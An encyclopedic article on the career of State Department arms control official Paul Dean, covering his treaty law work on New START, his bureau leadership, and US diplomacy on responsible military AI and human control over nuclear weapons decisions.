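# Paul Dean: Career of a US State Department Arms Control Official

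## What post did Paul Dean hold, and what was he responsible for?

Paul Dean is an American lawyer who worked at the US Department of State from 2003 to 2025. He spent most of that time as a treaty lawyer and finished as Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary (PDAS), the second-ranking official in the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS). He held that post in May 2024, when he publicly invited China and Russia to declare that only humans would ever decide to use nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, hired him to lead its nuclear policy programme.

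### Second in command

The State Department divides its work among bureaus, some for regions of the world and others for subjects. An assistant secretary, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, usually heads a bureau and reports to an under secretary. Dean's bureau, which handled arms control, was one of three that answered to the under secretary for arms control and international security. According to the U.S. State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, that official oversees the negotiation, implementation and verification of agreements in the field. Of the other two bureaus, one handled nonproliferation and the other, Political-Military Affairs, handled arms sales and relations with the Pentagon.

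Several deputies serve under the assistant secretary, and each supervises a few offices. Mallory Stewart, who later became Dean's superior, had been one of them. Stewart oversaw the bureau's offices for emerging security challenges and for chemical and biological weapons from 2015 to 2017, according to *Mallory Stewart* from the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF), a non-profit in the mapping and satellite intelligence field. The principal deputy ranks above the other deputies, helps the assistant secretary run the whole bureau, and normally takes charge when the top post is empty.

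The State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs* (2024) describes such a leadership team in the neighbouring bureau. One assistant secretary, one principal deputy assistant secretary (PDAS), three other deputies and a senior adviser oversaw 11 offices and roughly 500 staff. Employees singled out the PDAS for mentoring and for being easy to reach. That official had started in the bureau as an office director nine years before getting the job. Dean's bureau had the same ranks but did different work, so the comparison is limited.

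Much of a principal deputy's work, such as deciding which office handles what, clearing papers and finding staff, leaves little public record. Dean's activities in the spring of 2024 illustrate the more visible part of the job. He led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam for talks on military AI, chemical weapons and nuclear stability. He then took questions from six reporters across the Asia-Pacific region, five of whom asked about AI, in a session recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). On 30 May he was in The Hague to meet the head of the international chemical weapons watchdog.

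Dean spoke on these occasions for a policy that his superiors had set. In an answer about the slow pace of nuclear disarmament, he told the reporters that the United States was prepared to engage "without preconditions" but not "without accountability", and credited the first part to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Stewart had used nearly the same words a month earlier in an interview with the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes a journal on the subject. Dean was a career official in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the permanent civil service, so unlike a political appointee, he did not have to leave when the presidency changed hands.

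### What the bureau handled

Congress wrote the core of the bureau's work into law in 1999. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance*, the head of the bureau supervises all the department's work on verifying arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament agreements and judging compliance with them. Verification means finding out what another state is doing, through inspections, exchanged data, satellites and other intelligence. Judging compliance is the next step, deciding whether what the analysts found amounts to a breach. Because so much of the evidence is secret, the law also makes the assistant secretary the main link between policy officials and the intelligence agencies on these questions.

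The results go to Congress, chiefly in an annual compliance report. In the April 2023 edition, the U.S. State Department (2023) covered the United States' own record and then those of other countries, starting with New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty that limited both sides' long-range nuclear weapons.

The bureau also negotiated with other governments, work Stewart described in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, the interview Kimball and Giacomo (2024) published in May. In November 2023, Stewart had met a Chinese counterpart for the first US-Chinese arms control talks in several years. The talks had achieved little, and the Chinese side had not taken up even a modest American proposal that each country notify the other of missile tests. The bureau was also gathering support for a ban on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which 37 countries had by then adopted as national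 policy or law, and backing a Japanese effort to revive talks on a treaty to end production of the material for nuclear bombs.

Dean had to defend this slow record to people who wanted more progress. Daniel Hurst of *The Guardian* asked him what he would say to Australia, which was considering whether to sign the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, an outright ban. Dean replied that there were "no shortcuts" to disarmament and that critics should direct their frustration at the real obstacles, by which he meant Moscow and Beijing. Hurst also asked why the ban had proved so popular in Australia's region, and Dean said he might not be the best person to explain that.

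Chemical weapons were another large part of the job. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles. The remaining task was to stop such weapons from coming back. When Dean met the organisation's director-general, Fernando Arias, in The Hague, he offered to have American officials coach their Lebanese counterparts on chemical safety rules, an emergency response plan and the laws that the convention requires (OPCW, 2024).

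Four weeks later Dean's post gained a formal power in this area. Each member of the convention has a "national authority", an office that deals with the organisation and sees that the country keeps its obligations. On 25 June 2024 the under secretary, Bonnie Jenkins, signed the U.S. State Department's *Re-Delegation of the Functions and Authorities* (2024), which delegated the functions of the US authority's director to three officials in ADS: the assistant secretary, the principal deputy and the director of the chemical and biological weapons office. Any of the three could exercise them, though Jenkins and the department's top leaders could still do so themselves.

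The bureau also ran the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a 24-hour message centre that exchanges treaty notifications and crisis communications with more than 50 countries. Its Office of Emerging Security Challenges handled new military technology. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the bureau in its guide to US agencies. The guide's entry, *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, lists the office's subjects as space security, missile defence cooperation, the polar regions, cyber stability and the security implications of AI.

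### A new name in November 2023

The bureau had changed its name several times before Dean arrived. According to the U.S. State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance*, it was set up in December 1999 as the Bureau of Verification and Compliance, renamed in 2006, and renamed again in October 2010 as the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC). The department changed the name to Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability on 13 November 2023, according to *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed*, a Global Security Review article by Curtis McGiffin of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies.

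McGiffin quoted the official announcement, in which the department gave the bureau "key responsibilities" on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum computing. The AI work began before the renaming, however, since the Office of Emerging Security Challenges had worked on the first REAIM summit, an international meeting on military AI held in The Hague nine months earlier, in February 2023. The emphasis of the bureau's mission statements also changed. In August 2022, the U.S. State Department's *Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance* (2022) opened with treaties, other agreements and confidence-building measures as tools for deterring conflict. Two years later, the U.S. State Department's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability* (2024) gave prominence to "responsible behavior" in space, under the sea, in the Arctic and with new military technologies, including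 AI.

McGiffin welcomed the word "deterrence" and said the other two were dropped because so many arms control treaties had been suspended or abandoned that there was much less left to verify. McGiffin is a deterrence advocate, but the state of New START supports this explanation. The law had not changed, though. In testimony for a House subcommittee about plans to reorganise the department, Yleem Poblete, who headed the bureau in 2018 and 2019, pointed out that presidents still nominate its chief under the title Congress chose in 1999, Verification and Compliance (Poblete, 2025).

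### When Dean became principal deputy

No published biography of Dean gives the date of his appointment, so it has to be inferred from other dates. He was at the US embassy in The Hague until some point in 2021. The earliest dated page that gives him the title is USGIF's *Paul Dean*, last updated on 22 November 2023, nine days after the bureau was renamed. The page has the bureau's new name in the heading and the old one in the text.

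Dean first ran the bureau from 13 March 2022 until 18 April, when Stewart was sworn in. Some lists of office-holders call him acting assistant secretary for those five weeks, and others call him "Senior Bureau Official", a label the department uses for someone who leads a bureau without holding the top post. He had probably become PDAS by that March, since the principal deputy is the usual stand-in, but this is not certain because the department can put another official in charge.

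When Dean took over, the bureau had not had a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary since Poblete left in June 2019, and he was its fourth temporary head in a row. The vacancy lasted about 19 months under Trump and another 15 under Biden, though at Stewart's nomination hearing before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, a senator blamed "a weakened AVC Bureau" on neglect under the Trump administration.

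The table sets out Dean's posts. Most of the dates come from two biographies, Sandia National Laboratories' *Paul Dean*, which is the fullest, and NTI's shorter *Paul Dean*. *Paul B. Dean*, a profile from the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for civil servants, gives the year he joined the department.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Joins the State Department; works as an attorney-adviser in the Office of the Legal Adviser |
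| 2009–2010 | Legal adviser to the US delegation negotiating New START in Geneva; then lead executive branch lawyer for its ratification |
| 2011–2014 | Head of the US Treaty Office |
| Between 2014 and 2018 | Head of the legal office for nonproliferation and arms control, and of the Legal Adviser's management office |
| 2018–2021 | Legal counselor, US embassy in The Hague |
| Probably by March 2022, to 2025 | Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary, AVC (ADS from November 2023); also US commissioner to the Bilateral Consultative Commission |
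| 13 March–18 April 2022 | Acting head of the bureau |
| January–May 2025 | Acting Assistant Secretary, ADS |
| Since May 2025 | Vice president, Global Nuclear Policy Program, NTI |

### Commissioner to a body that had stopped meeting

While he held the bureau job, the president also designated Dean as US commissioner to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials dealt with problems in carrying out New START. The treaty let each side inspect the other's nuclear bases, and the commission was responsible for settling practical disputes about inspections, such as what an inspector could see and how a team would enter the country. The treaty required the commission to meet twice a year.

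Inspections and commission meetings had largely stopped by the time Dean joined the bureau's leadership. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. The commission met in October 2021, for the first time since the pandemic began, but did not meet again. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, saying that Western sanctions over Ukraine kept its own teams from travelling to the United States. Lee (2022) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks*, that the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, denied that the sanctions had this effect.

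A week-long meeting in Cairo, due to open on 29 November 2022, was supposed to deal with this quarrel. Russia pulled out the day before it was due to open, at first without giving a reason. The next day its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, cited technical and political grounds, including the war in Ukraine, and insisted that "this is not a cancellation, but a postponement". The Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022) included that remark and the group's hope for an early new date. Instead, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

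Dean kept the title anyway, and USGIF's page still listed it that November. The date of his designation is not public either, and he may never have attended a commission session as commissioner. Without meetings or inspections, the United States had to judge Russian conduct from a distance. Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that US intelligence believed Russia had stayed within the treaty's limits through the end of 2023, but that the government could not be as confident in its assessments without the verification procedures. In September 2023, Washington had sent Moscow a note with ideas for what might follow the treaty, which expired in February 2026. Russia rejected them three months later, citing American support for Ukraine.

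In his May 2024 briefing, Dean could do little more than say that the United States "profoundly" regretted Russia's decision about a treaty he had helped draft, and urge Moscow to reverse it.

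## How did a treaty lawyer come to help run arms control policy?

Dean was a State Department lawyer for about 18 years before he joined the bureau's leadership. Much of his legal work concerned the kind of agreement the bureau negotiated and monitored.

Dean studied Greek and Latin at Florida State University, where he finished first in his class, and then law at the University of Texas. According to NTI, he was an articles editor of the *Texas Law Review*, one of the students who choose and edit its articles. He clerked for a federal judge in Texas and practised at Covington & Burling, a large Washington law firm.

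Dean started in corporate practice days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He said in his Service to America Medals citation that the attacks made him feel obliged to put his energy into something larger. He remembered talking about foreign policy with friends and thinking, "we should be a part of that". In 2003 he joined the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser ("L") as an attorney-adviser, or staff lawyer. His published biographies do not list his assignments for the next six years.

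### Drafting New START

START I, an earlier US-Russian arms treaty, expired in December 2009, and the two countries' inspections of each other's nuclear forces ended with it. Negotiators met in Geneva to write a replacement. Dean spent six months there as one of two legal counsels to a large American team from several agencies.

Most of what is public about his part comes from the award citation, which was meant to praise him. The two colleagues quoted in it, legal adviser Harold Koh and Newell Highsmith, were both senior lawyers in Dean's own office. Highsmith handled arms control and nonproliferation there from 1990 to 2017, according to Lawfare's *Newell Highsmith*. The citation includes no views from senators or Russian officials. It is therefore better evidence of Dean's tasks than of how much the outcome depended on him.

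Koh described the job as turning the concepts negotiators discuss into a binding legal document. New START, for example, counts each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it can carry. Negotiators can agree on that idea quickly, but it only works if the text also defines a heavy bomber and specifies when an aircraft stops being one. Dean drafted parts of the treaty and advised the delegation on the legal effect of various proposals.

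He also had to make sure the English and Russian texts had the same legal meaning. Both were equally authoritative, so a Russian word slightly broader than its English counterpart could have left the two countries with different obligations. Dean's biographies list Spanish, French, German, Latin and Ancient Greek among his languages but not Russian, so he presumably worked with the delegation's linguists on this.

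### Getting it through the Senate

The two presidents signed the treaty in April 2010, but under the Constitution it could not take effect without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. *International Law and Agreements* (Garcia, 2015), a guide written for Congress, distinguishes treaties from executive agreements, which do not need the Senate's consent. Dean became the executive branch's lead lawyer for the Senate approval stage.

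Dean began by working on the package of documents that the president sends to the Senate with a treaty. He wrote a 200-page legal analysis, probably the article-by-article commentary that such packages contain. Lawyers may go back to these commentaries long after the vote, when somebody disputes what a treaty means. In a 2013 Supreme Court case, *Brief for the United States*, by Verrilli, Carlin and colleagues, cited the analysis that had gone to the Senate with the Chemical Weapons Convention 20 years earlier.

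Senators then sent nearly 1,000 written questions, and Dean worked on the answers through the summer of 2010. He also prepared officials to testify and negotiated with senators and their staff over late objections. He said the process was at times "pretty confrontational."

Much of the trouble was over missile defence, because some senators feared that the treaty would restrict American systems. Its preamble acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had issued a statement suggesting that it might withdraw if American defences grew too much. Neither limited what the United States could build. One article did impose a narrow restriction by barring both countries from converting launchers for long-range missiles to hold defensive interceptors. Dean took Senate staff through the detailed provisions to show how little the treaty restricted.

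The citation credits him with finding ways to meet senators' concerns "while protecting presidential prerogatives". Any change to the treaty's text would have meant reopening the negotiation with Moscow, but senators could attach conditions and statements of interpretation to their resolution of consent. A lawyer in Dean's position therefore looked for wording that a doubtful senator could accept, without changing the treaty or restricting the president more than necessary.

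In December 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

The Russian legislature had not yet approved the treaty, and the Senate debate had worried officials in Moscow, who wanted to know what the additions to the resolution meant. Dean answered their questions in a series of talks with the Russian legal adviser, arguing that the treaty's essential obligations had not changed. The treaty entered into force in February 2011. According to the citation, Dean helped persuade the Russians. That is plausible, but they also had their own reasons for wanting limits on American weapons.

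### Running the Treaty Office

From 2011 to 2014 Dean headed the Treaty Office, which handles international agreements for L on every subject, from extradition to fishing. Michael Mattler succeeded him. Just Security's *Michael Mattler* describes the job as principal legal adviser to the department and other agencies on how the United States negotiates, concludes, carries out and interprets agreements. Mattler had been chief counsel to the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee during the New START debate, so the post went in succession to lawyers from the executive and Senate sides of that process.

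The office also decides, or helps decide, what kind of agreement the government is making. Officials who want to negotiate or sign an agreement must request authority under the Circular 175 procedure and include a legal memorandum. In an older edition of its manual, the State Department (1985) required this memorandum to explain thoroughly the legal basis for the type of agreement proposed. If there was doubt about whether the agreement had to be a treaty, the question went to the legal adviser, who could recommend consulting Congress. The choice can matter greatly because an administration that cannot get 67 votes in a full Senate may still be able to conclude an executive agreement.

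Other duties are more archival. The State Department's *11 FAM 750* (1985), another part of the manual, made the office responsible for *Treaties in Force*, the annual list of agreements that bind the United States, and for publishing the texts of agreements.

### Bond v. United States

While Dean ran the Treaty Office, the Supreme Court took up a case about how far Congress can go in carrying out a treaty. The case began in Pennsylvania, where Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and ordered another toxic compound online. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she spread them on Haynes's mailbox, car door handles and front doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes suffered a minor burn to her thumb. She complained to the local police, who suggested the powder might be cocaine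 and told her to take the car to a car wash. Postal inspectors eventually caught Bond on camera.

Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon. The second charge rested on a law that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what it forbids governments to do. The law covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the user has a "peaceful purpose". Bond pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the chemical weapon charge, and received a six-year sentence.

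Her lawyers argued that the law did not cover an ordinary poisoning, and that if it did, Congress had intruded on the states' power to deal with local crime. The government relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision about migratory birds, in which the Court held that Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty. Verrilli and colleagues warned that letting judges strike down applications of a treaty as "too local" would "hamstring U.S. treaty negotiators" and make other countries doubt American promises.

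The case was serious for treaty lawyers despite its odd facts. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser, filed a brief for six people who had held that office under presidents of both parties. He argued in Lawfare's *Bond v United States* that the Constitution already protects the states, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty and both houses must pass any law to implement it.

In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond in *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, called her conduct "an amateur attempt by a jilted wife to injure her husband's lover". The Court would not read a federal law as reaching "a purely local crime" unless Congress had clearly said so, and in this law it had not. The other three justices would have gone further and ruled that Congress lacked the power to punish Bond in this way.

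The majority thus left the 1920 precedent standing. It also did not decide whether the convention required the United States to punish assaults like Bond's. As ASIL's *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority* explains, the Court indicated that state laws could meet any such obligation. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, Congress could still extend the federal law to cases like this one by saying so plainly, but is very unlikely to want to.

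Dean's role in the case is hard to establish. Biographies from Sandia National Laboratories and USGIF both say he "appeared before the U.S. Supreme Court" in it in 2013, but they share almost all their wording, so they probably count as one source. Appearing before a court normally means representing a party there, and the court records do not show Dean doing so.

The Supreme Court's docket, *Carol Anne Bond, Petitioner v. United States*, shows that the only lawyers who argued the case on 5 November 2013 were Paul Clement, for Bond, and Donald Verrilli, the solicitor general, for the government. The government's main brief lists six lawyers, all from the Justice Department, as does the published opinion, Roberts's *Bond v. U.S.* (2014). The earlier *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Monaco and Vander Jagt, 2012), which opposed Supreme Court review, also lists nobody from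 the State Department.

Dean did not argue the case or sign either brief. He may well have helped prepare the case, since the Justice Department would naturally consult the head of the Treaty Office about a treaty, and he may have attended the argument. No public record confirms either. NTI's biography of him does not mention the case.

### Two more legal offices

After the Treaty Office, Dean led two other parts of L. One was the Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control, whose lawyers covered the subjects he later handled as a policy official. The office's work included sanctions, weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, missile defence and space, all of which Mallory Stewart worked on as a lawyer there, according to the biography on the USGIF site.

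There is no public account of why the department chose Dean for the arms control bureau's second-ranking post. The closest thing to an explanation is Stewart's earlier career, which shows that a lawyer from L could make the move. Stewart joined L in 2002, a year before Dean, and left it to become one of the bureau's deputies. A principal deputy helps decide what to ask for, while a legal adviser tells officials what an agreement permits and how to write down what they want.

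Dean's other post was head of L's Office of Management, which handles legal questions about the department's own administration. His biographies mention experience with "State Department information controls", which he probably gained in this job.

Dean was a finalist for a Service to America Medal in 2011 for his work on New START. In 2016 he won a Presidential Rank Award, which goes to senior career officials, and in 2017 he won a Burton Award for public service in government, from a programme that honours lawyers.

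### Legal counselor in The Hague

In 2018 Dean became legal counselor at the US embassy in The Hague. Sandia National Laboratories says he represented the United States before "consent-based" tribunals, which can hear a case only if the countries involved have accepted their authority. The biographies do not name the tribunals or the cases. The Hague is home to the International Court of Justice, where Iran was then suing the United States over sanctions and frozen assets, and to the tribunal that the two countries set up in 1981 to settle claims against each other.

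He also managed relations with the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. The United States has never joined the court, and relations were unusually bad during his posting. The court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, wanted to investigate alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including some by American personnel. The Trump administration revoked her US visa in 2019 and imposed financial sanctions on her and a colleague in 2020. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021, the year Dean's posting ended.

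Dean was therefore one of the American officials who had to deal with the court while his government was punishing its prosecutor. His statements to the court's staff and his advice to Washington are not public.

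## How did military AI come into his work, and what did he do with it?

The bureau covered AI before Dean joined its leadership. The U.S. State Department web page *Office of Emerging Security Challenges*, archived in December 2020, lists AI among that office's duties. The subject grew quickly while Dean was there.

### Research on AI and nuclear command

The bureau sponsored research on what could go wrong if AI were used in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the orders. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues reported the results for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US West Coast think tank, in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (February 2023).

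Nuclear command systems have to meet two competing requirements. The weapons must always be available when the proper authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. AI might help by detecting signs of an attack or advising commanders. But an enemy could tamper with its input data, and leaders who suspect tampering may not know what to believe.

Wehsener and colleagues ran a table-top exercise, a simulated crisis that participants talk through, and found that players trusted human advice more than machine advice. Policymakers also knew too little about AI to judge the systems they were supposed to rely on. The researchers thought the distrust might fade as people got used to such tools.

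They saw considerable obstacles to an arms control treaty on AI. Governments were unsure what they stood to gain or lose, and it was unclear whether to restrict the technology itself or particular uses of it. They instead proposed confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misreading each other. These included shared standards, training for policymakers, better crisis hotlines and promises to keep AI out of certain weapons.

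The State Department also sponsored a European Leadership Network study of how European countries and the main nuclear powers saw the problem. The Arms Control Association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023) describes the November 2023 event where Alice Saltini presented the study.

### The Political Declaration

The government launched its own confidence-building measure in the same month the first study came out. On 16 February 2023, Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins spoke at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, where the State Department unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Dean's bureau released the text. Much of it adapted principles the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in a journal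 of the American Society of International Law.

The declaration is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that it does not add to or change a country's obligations under international law. It is therefore neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, the two kinds of instrument Dean had dealt with as head of the Treaty Office. Endorsing governments promise to carry out the measures, make their support public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The text provides for no inspections, and no outside body judges whether a country has kept these promises.

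The revised text of November 2023, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures. Its scope is wide. Steene and Jenks count payroll, recruitment and intelligence software as military AI, along with weapons.

| Measure | What endorsing states should do |
|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt the principles |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep AI use within international law, and consider using AI to protect civilians better |
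| C | Have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons |
| D | Act to minimise unintended bias |
| E | Make sure the people involved take appropriate care |
| F | Use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit |
| G | Train those who use AI or approve its use to understand its limits and guard against automation bias |
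| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and check that those that keep learning have not lost safety features |
| J | Build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

No other government publicly endorsed the February version. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks count 32, while Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, counts 31, probably because only one of the counts includes the United States. The total reached 47 later that month, according to Defense and Munitions, and 54 by March 2024. Dean was still using that figure in May.

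Dean told reporters that China was not an endorser, although some web pages list it as one. The mistake may come from another document at the same summit, a general "call to action" on military AI that China did sign. At the summit, China recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

Dean promoted the declaration, but there is no evidence that he wrote it. Jenks and Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop it, credited civilian and military staff in the Defense and State departments, along with allies, but did not name Dean.

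### The nuclear clause that disappeared

The February text had twelve practices. The one on nuclear weapons called on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. DefenseScoop based its headline, *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, on that clause.

The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many of the countries the United States wanted as endorsers have no nuclear weapons and did not want to legitimise them by agreeing rules for their use. Depp was an outside analyst, but the explanation fits what is known about the endorsers. Austria, for example, became chair of one of the declaration's working groups, and the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt was a key architect of the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

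The negotiators also strengthened the measure on auditing and added a reference to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Depp approved of these changes but regretted the loss of the nuclear clause. He suggested pursuing it among the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises.

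By the time Dean spoke to the press in May 2024, he was promoting two separate commitments. Fifty-four countries had endorsed general rules for military AI that left out nuclear weapons, while only three governments had made the promise about nuclear weapons.

### A panel, a plenary and a trip to Asia

Dean's first documented public appearance on military AI was on 2 June 2023, at the Arms Control Association's annual meeting in Washington. The programme, the Arms Control Association's *Reducing Nuclear Threats in a Time of Peril* (2023), lists him on the last panel, "Risk and Regulation of AI in Nuclear Command and Control", with Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At that point the declaration still included its nuclear clause and had no foreign endorsers. The Arms Control Association (2023)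 posted a video of the discussion but does not seem to have published a transcript.

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024, though Dean mistakenly told reporters in early May that it had taken place "last month". Breaking Defense reported beforehand that military officers and civilian officials would meet behind closed doors at the University of Maryland, just outside Washington. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 people from 60 countries took part.

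They planned three working groups. The United States and Bahrain would lead one on assurance, meaning technical ways to show that a system is reliable. Canada and Portugal would lead another on accountability, and Austria would chair the third. Dean probably attended, since he later praised contributions from Singapore, South Korea and Japan, but his role at the meeting is not public.

His delegation to Singapore and Vietnam followed the same strategy of widening support. Singapore had already endorsed the declaration. In the briefing after the trip, Dean said the United States had sought out countries from every UN regional group and at different stages of using AI, so that the rules would reflect "a genuine international consensus".

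### The briefing of 2 May 2024

Dean gave his fullest public account of the policy in this online briefing. Fauzan Malufti of *Naval News*, in Jakarta, asked which AI technologies the United States was offering Southeast Asian militaries. In effect, this programme offered none. According to the U.S. State Department transcript, Dean said the declaration's measures were "the meta rules". They covered all technologies and applications, so a government could apply them to any AI system it later built or bought.

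Christopher Woody, a reporter in Bangkok, asked about using AI to monitor activity at sea. Dean used the question to explain the measure on defined uses. He did not want countries to buy an AI application and then have it do something its designers had not intended, because that could lead to mistakes and misinterpretation. Dean gave no example, but software trained to recognise fishing boats, for instance, might misidentify a naval vessel. He added that operators needed training, including in how to recognise and resist automation bias.

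He also spoke optimistically about the technology. He predicted that AI would change logistics and decision-making as well as combat, and that it would help armed forces base decisions on facts and meet their obligations under the laws of war. Dean often began such remarks with "I think", but the briefing is poor evidence of his personal views, because he was speaking on the record as an official and an official fact sheet on the declaration had made similar points.

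His remark about China and Russia came in reply to Colin Clark of the defence news site *Breaking Defense*. Clark said US policy was that a human must always make the final decision in an attack involving AI. He asked whether Washington would want a separate approach to cyberattacks in its talks with China, given their speed. Dean said he was not sure whether Clark meant nuclear weapons, then answered about those. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", he said, adding that the United States had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation."

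Dean did not answer the question about cyberattacks. He promised a human decision only for nuclear weapons, and none of the declaration's ten measures requires a person to approve each conventional attack or cyberattack. Fox News and other outlets reported the invitation to Beijing and Moscow.

Other officials handled the direct talks with China. When Masakatsu Ota of Kyodo News asked Dean whether US-Chinese discussions of military AI were making progress, Dean replied by describing the declaration. Twelve days later, an American delegation met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI risks. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the delegation, according to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024).

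### The pledge Dean wanted others to match

The commitment Dean cited dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the NPT. The three governments said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The clause later removed from the declaration had almost the same wording.

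Dean's version was simpler and narrower. He promised that a human would make the decision, while the 2022 pledge also covers the steps that lead up to the decision and those that carry it out. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, but its wording is broad enough to include it.

Dean was one of several officials who made this appeal. In 2023 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had proposed that the P5 keep a "human-in-the-loop" in nuclear command and control. Alexandra Bell, a deputy assistant secretary in Dean's bureau, repeated the call in Geneva in July 2024. Bell (2024) said in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* that the P5 had not reached consensus on Sullivan's proposals.

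GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, an article on Dean's appeal, cited an analyst who thought China might be reluctant to agree because Washington refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In September 2024, the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that revived the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign.

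Two months later, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had accepted the main point of Dean's invitation, though in a joint statement with the United States that left out the wording about informing and executing such decisions. No public evidence connects the agreement to Dean's briefing, and the leaders' own advisers had been working on the subject.

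Russia took longer to give its assurance about human judgment in nuclear matters, which came in a national report for the 2026 NPT review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia had called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

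### Can voluntary rules change what armies do?

Campaigners for a treaty attacked the Political Declaration from the start. An official at Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". In UN talks on such weapons, a clear majority of countries wanted binding rules, but the United States opposed them. To these critics, the declaration looked like an attempt to prevent a treaty.

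Mallory Stewart, Dean's superior, answered this objection in the interview with Kimball and Giacomo. She said a binding agreement might come eventually, but governments did not yet share a definition of AI, and a treaty could be out of date almost at once. She noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members update its lists of chemicals. That example also supports the case for a binding treaty, because it shows that negotiators can write one that allows for technical change, though her point about definitions is harder to answer.

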